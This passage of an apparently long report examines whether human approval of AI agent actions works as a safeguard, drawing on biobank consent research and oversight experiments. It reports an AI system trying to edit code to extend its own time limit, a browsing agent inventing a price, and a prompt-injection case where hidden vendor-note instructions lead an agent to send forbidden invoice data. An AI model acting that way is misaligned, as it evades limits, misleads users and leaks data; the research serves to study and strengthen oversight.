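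Green's evidence predates AI agents and largely concerns tools that give one score or recommendation at a time. An agent may ask for dozens of decisions in an hour, which makes it harder to pay attention to each one. But whether to delete a folder is often easier to judge than whether a stranger will commit a crime, so his findings may not apply to agents.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

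One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, which turned a small accident into a major one. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the indirect reading was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a pipe that helped set off the accident, but the early headlines blamed human error.

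In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and it disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever it was running. The safety driver was looking down, possibly at a television show. Within about a week, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

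Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish thinks it mattered that the technicians couldn't have known about the overdoses, and that investigators had already spent months studying the causes by the time the story became public.

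A user who approves an AI agent's action is probably more exposed to blame than those technicians. The log contains the command, the time and the user's "yes", so the user appears to have known what would happen. The permission prompt, which was supposed to put the user in control, may therefore create evidence for blaming them.

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and the operators in her cases did make mistakes. The Uber driver should have been watching the road, but her mistake doesn't excuse the people who disabled the brakes. Similarly, a user's careless approval doesn't excuse a developer. On Millum and Bromwich's account of consent, a researcher who hides a known risk can't rely on the participant's agreement. If a developer's own tests show that people approve many dangerous commands, the developer should at least tell users this before treating their approval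 as accepting responsibility.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

*Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which would include an agent that ranked job applicants. The requirement almost certainly wouldn't apply to the agent that repairs the booking system, even if that agent could delete every record the firm has.

The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

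- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system safely to a halt.

This roughly covers Passi and Singh's four conditions, so the lawmakers were asking for much more than a confirmation button. They also intended oversight to work alongside the Act's separate requirements for matters such as accuracy and cybersecurity, particularly to address risks that remain despite them.

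A sceptic would reply that the remaining risks are the ones people handle worst. As in Bainbridge's irony of automation, if the other safeguards work, the overseer sees few failures and gets little practice, and the failures that get through are likely to be the subtle ones.

The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that the deployer must also support them properly. But the Act largely lets deployers organize the work themselves. It doesn't specify how many cases one person may review in a day or how long each should take, and it doesn't require anyone to measure the catch rate. A court might interpret "effectively" as requiring results, but a deployer could also try to comply by appointing a trained person who has the power to overrule the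 system and never uses it.

The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, including for law enforcement. A second person helps if the first was tired or careless, but much less if the same picture would fool them both.

Nobody can judge how well Article 14 works because it doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed most of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For high-risk AI inside products, Leaseurope (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

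### What sceptics would rely on instead

Sceptics would rely mostly on protections that don't depend on anyone's attention. In the earlier example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and an approver refuses 4 of the 10, so 6 go ahead. If the firm also gave the agent only a copy of the database and no means of paying anyone, 7 of the 10 would be impossible. If the approver still caught 40% of the other 3, an average of 1.8 would go ahead. If the approver stopped reading altogether, all 3 would go ahead, compared with 10 if the firm had relied on approval alone.

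Passi and Singh recommend that users set such limits before the agent starts, including which folders and outside services it can use and how much computing time it can spend. The agent must not be able to change these limits. In 2024 Sakana AI was testing a system that automates research, and when experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Firms can make many of the remaining actions reversible. Deleted records could go to a holding folder for thirty days, and refunds could wait in a queue until the evening. The safest default is for the agent to do nothing until it gets an answer, so that an approver's silence doesn't count as approval. But some actions, such as sending an email, can't be made reversible because they are useful only when they take effect outside the firm's control.

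Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to reserve the approver's attention for decisions that need it. Software can check whatever doesn't take human judgement, and the agent can submit finished work for review instead of interrupting at every step. They also suggest that firms test approvers by planting known errors in an agent's proposals, as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. An approver who missed several errors would take a break or get more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results against staff.

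Planted errors would help produce the evidence that Green wants governments to have. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show that any human oversight it planned would work. The public would then review the case before the agency could adopt the tool. It would be fair to ask the same of a company that counts approval as a safeguard for its AI agents.

Passi and Singh want organizations to secure audit rights before they adopt an agent, in case something goes wrong. The developer would have to keep the relevant logs, hand them over after an incident and allow an independent review. The organization would also decide in advance who can stop the agent, cancel its passwords or order it to redo the work. A hospital or a bank might get these terms, but a small booking firm can't negotiate with OpenAI. Small firms would need regulators to impose these duties on developers,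 or developers to accept them voluntarily.

### Why it still matters to ask

Access limits and backups protect against dangers that somebody foresaw, but a person can refuse for reasons that nobody thought to write down. Suppose the booking agent proposes to send a routine payment reminder to a customer whose husband died last week. The agent has permission to send reminders, and no automated check blocks this one. The owner may know nothing about databases, but he recognizes the customer's name and says no.

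People sometimes use this power well. Green discusses a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the wrong risk scores a computer gave them. He doesn't propose simply removing human oversight, and Passi and Singh think agents will always need it.

Asking permission also matters morally, even when it doesn't catch a problem. An agent that reorganizes a user's files without permission makes a decision that was his to make, even if he likes the result. A backup would let him undo the change, but he still would have had no say in it beforehand.

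This is a good reason to ask people about things they care about or know something about, but not much of a reason to ask about every command. A firm that interrupts its staff 200 times a day doesn't show them more respect than one that asks twice, and staff who are asked only twice will probably read the questions more carefully.

Approvers also have to be free to refuse in practice. If a manager counts how many refunds each employee processes in a day, an employee who stops to question one looks less productive. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore stop rewarding approvers for volume and give the job to people who don't benefit from approving.

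## What people understand when they consent to a biobank

People who are free to refuse still need to know what they would be refusing. Even on the view that people can consent to a system of governance, they need to understand a little about it, such as who will decide and how bad the worst case is. Researchers have often tested whether biobank donors understand this much, and the donors have mostly done poorly.

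The longest-running attempt to find out how much donors should understand, and how much they do, began with an effort to shorten the consent form. In *Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking*, Beskow, Friedman and colleagues (2010) fitted everything that US rules require and good practice recommends into two pages. To test whether people understood the short form better than a traditional one, they had to decide what a donor must understand.

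### An expert panel sets the standard

In *Informed consent for biobanking*, Beskow, Dombeck and colleagues (2015) put the question to 51 experts, including genome scientists, biobank managers, ethicists and people who could speak for research participants. The panel answered three online surveys anonymously and saw the group's earlier answers before each new round.

The experts read a sample consent form with 16 sections. For each section, they wrote the least that a donor would have to say, in the donor's own words, for the consent to be valid. They were to imagine a study coordinator comparing the donor's answer with theirs. If the donor missed something essential, the coordinator would explain the topic again. If the donor still couldn't answer, the biobank would turn them away, so the experts knew from the start that a demanding standard would exclude people.

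The first round produced 238 pieces of information. By the third round, the team had reduced these to a sentence or two per topic, and at least 70% of the 47 remaining experts accepted the wording on 15 of the 16 topics. The exception was a US law against genetic discrimination, which about half of the experts thought donors didn't need to understand at all. One of the 15 was a legal certificate that protects research data, and the experts agreed that donors don't need to understand anything about it.

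This was already a modest standard. The only risk of taking part that donors had to understand was that somebody might get access to their information. Dougherty's account of consent would also require them to have a rough idea of how likely that is and how much harm it could do. Exactly 70% of the experts accepted the statement about risk, and most of the others thought it required too little.

### A third of the public falls short

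The team turned the list into 21 true-or-false questions and refined them in about 60 interviews. In a national online survey published in 2017, they randomly gave people either the simplified form or a traditional one, then quizzed them with these questions. Anyone who got a question wrong reread that part of the form and answered another question on the same topic.

*Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting* (Kasperbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) reports that people scored 83% on average at the first attempt, but only 20% got everything right. Rereading and retesting helped a great deal. *Exploring understanding of "understanding"* (Beskow and Weinfurt, 2019) reports that about a third still fell short of full marks, after weighting the sample to match English-speaking adults in the United States. By the panel's standard, none of these people could have given valid consent.

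Requiring full marks on 21 questions at the first attempt is harsh. Someone with a 95% chance of getting each question right would manage all 21 only about a third of the time. With a second try at each mistake, the same person would succeed about 95% of the time, so careless slips can't explain most of the failures that remained after the retest. Luck also helped some people pass, since a person who guesses on two true-or-false questions has a one in four chance of getting both right.

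### The panel changes its mind

Beskow and Weinfurt then went back to the panel. For each question, they showed the experts how many people had failed twice and asked what should happen to them. The experts could recommend letting these people enrol, turning them away, having someone explain the topic again, or something else.

The panel stood by many of the points it had called essential, but it no longer agreed on others, where more than 30% of the experts were now willing to enrol people who had got the question wrong. Kasperbauer and colleagues report that in this round about half the panel wanted more explanation, about half would have enrolled people without it, and only a small minority would have turned anyone away. These people had already had a second chance, and the experts who chose more explanation avoided saying what should happen if a third one failed too.

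Beskow and Weinfurt later interviewed about half the panel, and one expert said, "We all kinda backed down." Several described the figures as a reality check, because they had assumed practically everyone would understand such basic points. About half the panel had PhDs, which may have made them more likely to assume this. A few thought the figures were irrelevant to what consent requires and showed only which topics needed a better explanation.

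More than three-quarters of those interviewed still thought donors should have a minimum level of understanding, but most wanted that minimum to be low. They argued that biobank research carries little risk, and that ethics boards and oversight committees protect donors whether or not they understand everything.

Some of those who wanted no minimum level of understanding thought that teaching and testing every donor would burden research more than the gain in understanding justified. Others appealed to autonomy, including one ethicist who said that if people would rather think about lunch during the explanation, researchers should respect that. Millum and Bromwich describe a similar case, a patient named Billy who stares out of the window while his doctor talks.

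About half of those interviewed would have enrolled people who fell below the minimum level of understanding, including roughly a third of those who wanted a minimum. One was troubled to find that she cared so much about the wording of consent forms yet wouldn't turn away somebody who hadn't understood them. Others would have enforced the minimum. "If we're going to get consent, it ought to mean something," one said, and another worried that donors who had misunderstood the project would pass their mistakes on to their communities.

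Beskow and Weinfurt also asked about a late-stage trial of a new cancer drug, which could seriously harm participants. All the experts said that understanding mattered more there, but nearly all kept their view about whether to turn away people who didn't understand. If low risk had been their main reason for enrolling such people in a biobank, more of them should have changed their view for the cancer trial. Many probably just didn't want to refuse a willing volunteer.

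### Donors in hospitals and clinics

People in an online survey can read at their own pace, but they have little reason to concentrate because they won't be giving blood. Kasperbauer and colleagues tested people who had enrolled in a biobank. A recruiter had handed these patients a tablet with a consent form while they waited at US clinics to see a doctor or have a blood test. The team had already cut the form from over 2,600 words to about 1,200.

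Starting the next day, 114 of these donors answered 11 questions from Beskow's quiz, with "I don't know" as an extra option. They got 53% right on average, and nobody got full marks. The team then added six bullet points to the end of the form, mostly on topics donors had misunderstood, and tested 144 new donors, who also averaged 53%.

The table shows some of these results next to the panel's third-round votes. The panel voted on its whole statement about each topic, and some statements covered more than the point shown.

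| What the donor should know | Experts who accepted the panel's statement | Donors who got it right, first form | Donors who got it right, revised form |
|---|---|---|---|
| They won't share in any profits | 91% | 87% | 78% |
| They can leave the biobank | 87% | 77% | 76% |
| They shouldn't expect individual results | 85% | 77% | 72% |
| The biobank keeps samples indefinitely unless they leave | 98% | 59% | 64% |
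| The biobank collects information from their medical records | 98% | 34% | 35% |
| Somebody could get access to their information | 70% | 19% | 26% |
| Their information may go into a shared database | 83% | 3% | 8% |

Most donors knew that they could withdraw and that they wouldn't make money. Only 3% knew that their information might go outside the biobank, although most of the risk comes from this. Random guessing would have produced a much higher figure, so many donors must have wrongly assumed that their information stayed in the biobank.

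The gap between 53% here and 83% in the national survey is hard to interpret because the clinic donors answered fewer questions, could choose "I don't know", and usually took the quiz several days after reading the form. Some had probably forgotten what they read, and others had never really read it. One donor said they had felt very rushed because they had three appointments that day and the first was running late.

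Richter, Krawczak and colleagues (2017), in *Broad consent for health care–embedded biobanking*, tested German patients while they were deciding whether to consent. They approached 760 outpatients in Kiel, and 550 completed the questionnaire. About 87% of these gave broad consent to research on blood and tissue left over from their care. The first group, of 296 patients, answered correctly on 2.5 of 6 topics on average.

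Richter and colleagues then rewrote the information brochure in shorter, simpler sentences without changing its content, and the next 254 patients averaged 3.3. The share who knew that data protection has limits rose from 21% to 56%. The second group was older and included more men, but the improvement remained after the team adjusted for age, sex and education.

Even with the better brochure, only 46% understood how wide a range of research the hospital might do, and only 32% understood that outside researchers might use their samples. Misunderstanding the range is especially serious for broad consent, because a donor who doesn't realize that the research is open-ended can hardly have agreed to let a committee choose it.

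### Whether clearer forms help

The rewritten brochure in Kiel produced one of the better results for clearer writing. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* tested the idea on over 4,200 people joining START, an HIV treatment trial, and found a median score of 13 out of 16 both at the sites that used the short form and at those that used the long one. In *Improving Translation and Cultural Appropriateness of Spanish‐Language Consent Materials for Biobanks*, readers of the simplified form averaged 12.8 out of 15 and readers of the traditional form 13.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

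Kasperbauer and colleagues describe two more encouraging studies. At a breast cancer biobank, donors who read a standard form got 58% of questions right, and those who read a simplified one got about 65%. In the other study, an interactive video improved scores, but the consent process then took more than 18 minutes, which is a long time for a busy clinic.

Showing people which questions they got wrong and letting them try again, as Beskow's team did in the national survey, seems more promising than shortening the form. With a shorter form, people still have to notice for themselves what they have misunderstood. If they see which answers were wrong, they can find their misunderstandings without having to go through another explanation of things they already know.

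### What the tests measure

Many studies test what people remember, which can differ from what they understood when they agreed. D'Abramo and colleagues describe a US study in which 25% of participants didn't recall signing a consent form. In a Swedish biobank, only 32% of donors knew that they could withdraw. A donor who understood the form when signing it gave valid consent even if they later forgot it, but forgetting does weaken their right to withdraw.

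Testing people straight after an explanation can instead overstate their understanding. *Health care users’ acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials*, a study in Uganda, found that most people understood the main points of a draft form, but acknowledges that the score may be too high for this reason.

Asking people whether they understood is much less useful. At a Canadian hospital, 78% of donors felt that the consent discussion had told them enough, according to *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare* (2025). Yet only 48% recalled that other hospitals or universities might use their samples, and only 20% recalled that drug companies might. *Biobanking across Africa* (2026) describes this gap as routine. In one South African project that combined health screening with a biobank, some people who said they understood the study recalled nothing about the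 biobank.

Quizzes can also mark a sensible answer wrong. In the Spanish-language study, several people failed a question about whether they would benefit personally, even though they had understood the form. They pointed out that they could benefit if the biobank found a serious, treatable illness and told them.

Several of Beskow's experts would rather have donors explain the project in their own words, because this shows what a person has misunderstood. But it takes trained staff and time, so it suits a clinic better than a website that enrols thousands of people. Vanderbilt University's medical centre, where Beskow later worked, offers a multiple-choice version of the quiz, which at least makes guessing harder.

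The panel originally set its standard for donors who explained things in their own words to a coordinator. It changed its mind because of failures on a true-or-false quiz that people took online with nobody to ask. A coordinator who patiently answered questions might have helped more people meet the standard, so the panel may have relaxed it more than the evidence required.

*Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent for Biobanking*, a systematic review by Eisenhauer, Tait and colleagues (2019), found that donors poorly understood the parts of consent specific to biobanks. Most of the studies it covered had authors or funding connected with a biobank, and biobanks have an interest in reporting that their donors are well informed. But the results are mostly unflattering, so that interest can't have distorted them too badly.

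It may have had more influence on which questions the researchers asked. Only one study in the review told people about moral risks, such as the chance that researchers will use a sample in a way the donor objects to, and tested whether people understood them. So there is very little evidence about whether donors understand the risk that critics of broad consent worry about most.

### Trust in place of understanding

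Most donors don't seem troubled by what they don't know. The genetic counsellor Kelly Ormond and her colleagues surveyed 200 people who had recently joined NUgene, a biobank at Northwestern University. Most were confident that it would protect their privacy. Ormond told Relias Media, in *Giving informed consent to biobank participants*, that this confidence seemed to come from faith in the institution rather than knowledge of its protections.

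*Biobank Participants' Attitudes Toward Data Sharing and Privacy* reports similar findings from interviews with 22 other new donors, who said they had answered a knowledge test largely by relying on their trust in the healthcare system. *The research relationship* reports that participants in UK Biobank focus groups in 2025 likewise said the details of their original consent didn't matter much to them, and that they expected the biobank to take care of the ethics.

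Donors also want to help. In Kiel, most people who consented gave reasons such as helping future patients or gratitude to their doctors. *Attitudes of blood and plasma donors towards biobanking for longitudinal health research* (2025) reports that 73% of 409 donors had never heard of a biobank or weren't sure. But after reading a definition, almost all said they would definitely or probably let a biobank use what was left of their donations.

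Some ethicists conclude that trust is a good basis for a decision with little risk. People trust pilots and pharmacists, and few donors have the time to study data protection. But trust is a poor substitute for understanding when it rests on a mistake about what the institution does. More than half of the donors in Ormond's study believed they would learn which genetic diseases they might develop. A patient may also trust a hospital because its doctors act in her interests, but its biobank mainly serves future patients. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum argued for a higher standard of understanding when patients might think research will affect their own care.

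Richter and colleagues suggest that information for donors should emphasize helping others, because this influences people's decisions more than facts do. That might well increase enrolment, but it would make the brochure more like an advertisement. If donors already rely on goodwill instead of information, a biobank has more reason to present the uncomfortable facts prominently.

### Requirement or aspiration

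In *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"*, Beskow and Weinfurt conclude that understanding may be better seen as an aspiration than as a requirement. Researchers would then have to explain things well and try to make sure that donors understood, but could enrol those who didn't. The paper drew thirteen published replies, with titles ranging from "Ignorance Isn't Bliss" to "Rejecting 'Understanding'".

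The panel's retreat has two plausible explanations, so it doesn't settle the matter. The first is that the original standard was too high. The experts considered the form one section at a time, and one of them worried that this would make the list too long. When they later had to imagine turning someone away for not knowing whom to call with questions, some realized that the point had never been essential, and they were right to drop it.

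But the experts may also have given up a sound standard because it would have excluded too many people. They had known all along that people who failed would be excluded. They learned only how many would fail, which has no bearing on whether a fact is essential. If a third of donors didn't know that the biobank would take their blood, that fact would still be essential to their consent.

There can still be good reason to lower a standard of consent that is hard to meet. On Dougherty's account, it counts against a standard if it rules out low-risk research that donors want to support. An expert could honestly say, "I would ask for more understanding if it were easier to achieve," without implying that the dropped facts never mattered. The biobank then has a duty to make up for the missing understanding with better protection. Beskow and Weinfurt advise research teams to find out how many people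 would meet a threshold before setting it. This is practical, but a team that follows the advice too closely will end up requiring only what people already know.

A better way to choose the essential facts is to ask which ones would change a donor's decision. Beskow, Hammack-Aviran and Brelsford (2020), in *Developing model biobanking consent language*, interviewed 32 people in Nashville about a hypothetical biobank, using a new form and questions about the participants' values. At first 75% were willing to join, but after considering the information more closely, 66% were, or about three fewer people.

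In Kiel, knowing more changed people's opinions but apparently not their decisions. The hospital never told donors what research on their samples found, even when the findings might matter to their health. Among patients who had the clearer brochure, 71% opposed this policy, compared with 48% before, yet a larger share of them consented.

Most donors would probably still consent if they understood everything, but a few would not, and overall comprehension scores can't identify them. A biobank could find more of them by asking each donor a few questions about the facts most likely to put someone off, such as open-ended research and data sharing with companies, and correcting any mistakes immediately.

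It should also treat a false belief as more serious than a gap in knowledge. A donor who says "I don't know" about data sharing may be content to leave it to the biobank, but one who is sure that her information will never leave the building has agreed to something the biobank isn't offering. One of Beskow's experts would have turned away anyone who consented because they believed their privacy was completely guaranteed. That seems right if the donor still believes this after a patient explanation, even when the risk is low, because her reason for consenting suggests she would refuse if she knew the truth.

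## How often people catch a harmful action they are asked to approve

Researchers can test whether people make the right decision when asked to approve an AI agent's actions. They mix harmful proposals with harmless ones and measure the catch rate, which is the share of harmful proposals the approver refuses. A comprehension quiz can show that a donor misunderstood a biobank, but not that she made the wrong decision.

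### A dangerous command among routine ones

The largest test of this kind comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

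Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is hardly more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Six commands are too few for a firm conclusion, but they give no sign that people make up for what the classifier misses.

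Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who saw it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Approval fatigue could explain this difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been clicking quickly from the start.

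The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to a typical developer, because the workspace was artificial and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer would probably take more care with a command that would delete her own firm's database. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the task easier.

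More importantly, Anthropic doesn't report how often these testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have the same catch rate without reading any of them.

### When the prompt is in plain language

People do better when they can understand the request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people who don't work in software. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant that handled a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in ordinary words, including any money, data or recipient involved.

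The participants refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. They refused a public post announcing that the user was travelling 79% of the time, but a call to the airport to confirm a flight only 12% of the time. The call would do little harm, and many travellers would welcome it. Yan measured whether an action exceeded the task, not whether it did harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the point that whether an action is risky depends on context and on how much risk a person will tolerate. A catch rate therefore depends partly on who decides what counts as harmful.

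Another 35 participants first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Part of the difference arose because people who strongly objected to a kind of action had already chosen "never" and didn't see those prompts. That can't explain all of it, because 60% of the excessive actions went ahead in this group even when the total includes those their rules blocked. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already dealt with the risk. Yan also recruited some of this group later instead of assigning everyone at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

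### When the harm is spread over several steps

In the tests by Anthropic and Yan, an approver could find reason to object by looking at the action itself. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that often look harmless on their own in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the approval prompt shows that the user has forbidden sending this data.

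This happens outside experiments too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One prompt showed "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that script.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, based on four principles. The first is to restate the user's intent. The ledger quotes the original restriction ("summary totals only") word for word, so the approver doesn't have to remember it. The second is to bind the approval to the exact action. The ledger takes the tool, file and recipient from separate monitoring software, never from the agent's description, and the software checks again if any of these change after the approval.

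The other two principles concern how the action connects to what came before. First, the ledger shows the combined consequence in one place. In this case, the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the auditor would receive it if it were sent. The approver, not the ledger, judges whether this breaks the rule. Second, every claim must be checkable. The approver can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the ledger shows a gap if evidence is missing.

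Hossain and colleagues tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers, whom they recruited through social media and divided among four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful proposals, for 960 decisions in all.

| What the approver saw | Harmful proposals approved | Benign proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt: a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
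| The description and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| All of that, with the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The ledger: the same facts as the log, linked into a consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People approved harmful proposals about 31 percentage points less often with the ledger than with the plain prompt. More than 22 of those points came from giving people more information. The other 8 came from moving from the log to the ledger, which only organizes the same facts. After adjusting for differences between the scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that this last step reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Organizing the facts may therefore have had no effect. The experiment couldn't settle whether it did, because it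 had 20 people per prompt and no analysis plan registered in advance.

The case for showing the facts at all is much stronger, but the ledger takes twice as long to read as the plain prompt. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day would spend about 28 minutes on them instead of 14, and volunteers found the work considerably more demanding.

The ledger also gave no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files.

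The study is also limited because the volunteers saw only correct statements. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software recognized 107 of 120 violations, reported that it lacked evidence for 6, and missed 7. An approver who got a reassuring but wrong statement might do worse than one who got a plain prompt. Hossain and colleagues say this is the next thing to test.

### People who edit plans can make them worse

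Plan approval gives people more to look at and usually more time. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed. Some people could edit the plan before the agent started, some could approve or change each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan.

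Most people trusted whatever plan they got. Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% rightly trusted a sound plan, but only 3% to 27% rightly distrusted a flawed one. People who could edit the plan were no better at telling the two apart. He and colleagues think people trusted flawed plans because the plans were clearly laid out and mentioned most of what the user had asked for, so they looked right.

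Editing helped with one flawed plan. The user wanted two currency exchanges, but the plan put both in one step and the agent could take only one action per step, so the second exchange never happened. This task always failed without editing and succeeded 10% to 13% of the time with it. But people also edited the sound plans, whose average quality fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Across all six tasks, editing made the plans slightly worse.

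These results are old for the field. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and some of its mistakes came from a format that today's agents don't use. Each task also had a right answer, so the results don't reflect the value of editing a plan to suit one's own taste. Still, the damage people do to sound plans may matter more as agents improve, because a larger share of plans will be sound.

Approving individual steps helped somewhat more reliably. In one task, a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent got 3% to 6% of the trips right when it worked alone and 22% to 23% when people could approve or change each step. Even then, more than three-quarters of the trips went wrong. On the other tasks, the benefit was too small or too uneven for He and colleagues to be sure of it.

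### Displays that speed up checking but raise false confidence

If approvers miss errors because an agent's record of its work is long and tedious, a clearer display should help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried one with Magentic-UI, an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In a first round, users asked it whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made up an estimate. Only three of the users noticed, and they didn't reach the right answer either.

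The researchers then built a display with a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from each item to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both the old display and the new one to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

With the new display, people took an average of 230 seconds to recognize a wrong answer, down from 271. Their overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose only because they stopped rejecting correct answers.

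They were also more confident in their judgements when they missed an error, averaging 4.82 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.64. The size of this effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants, but its direction is worrying.

A detail of the design may explain this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ticked off a requirement whenever the agent's own record showed it as met, even if the record was wrong, so an approver could see green ticks that only repeated the agent's mistake. The ledger takes its facts from software that never reads the agent's account, and people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the other prompts. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the source of the facts is the reason. But a developer designing a summary for approvers should at least avoid relying on the agent to judge whether it met the requirements.

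People can be falsely confident even without a special display. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had warned everyone that these covered only basic functions. People found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

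So asking approvers whether they are sure would reveal little. The time they spent was a better sign. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself, so requiring everyone to wait five more minutes wouldn't necessarily help.

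A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a while. People fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task where the checks had failed, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the real drop may be much smaller.

### The kinds of ignorance these experiments cover

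An approver may fail to foresee a consequence because they lack expertise, because the relevant facts are hidden or scattered, or because nobody can know it yet. Dissanayake and colleagues give the clearest evidence on expertise. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did, which suggests that experience with agents doesn't make up for a lack of programming knowledge.

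Expertise must have mattered in Anthropic's test too, since the whole command was on the screen. Attention must have mattered as well, and the published results don't separate the two effects. In the invoice case, an expert who saw only the plain prompt would have had no more reason to refuse than anyone else. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is therefore the best evidence about scattered facts, and it shows that supplying them helps a lot. The browsing agent's made-up aquarium price is also evidence about them, since it was a small detail in a long record and half of the users it affected missed it.

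None of these experiments involves consequences that nobody could foresee. The trip to Japan comes closest, because a person who read the plan couldn't tell which itinerary the agent would later choose. But when people had to approve that choice, it was on the screen, and the researchers knew whether it was right.

To calculate a catch rate, researchers have to know which proposals are harmful at the moment the participant answers. If a later step in a proposal depends on a reply that a customer hasn't written yet, they can't score the participant's answer as right or wrong.

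Researchers could instead let people approve a plan with any limits they chose, such as a maximum refund, and then run the plan many times, with and without those limits, using different customer replies. If the limits reduced the damage, approval would add some safety even though nobody foresaw the particular replies.

### How much an approval lowers the risk

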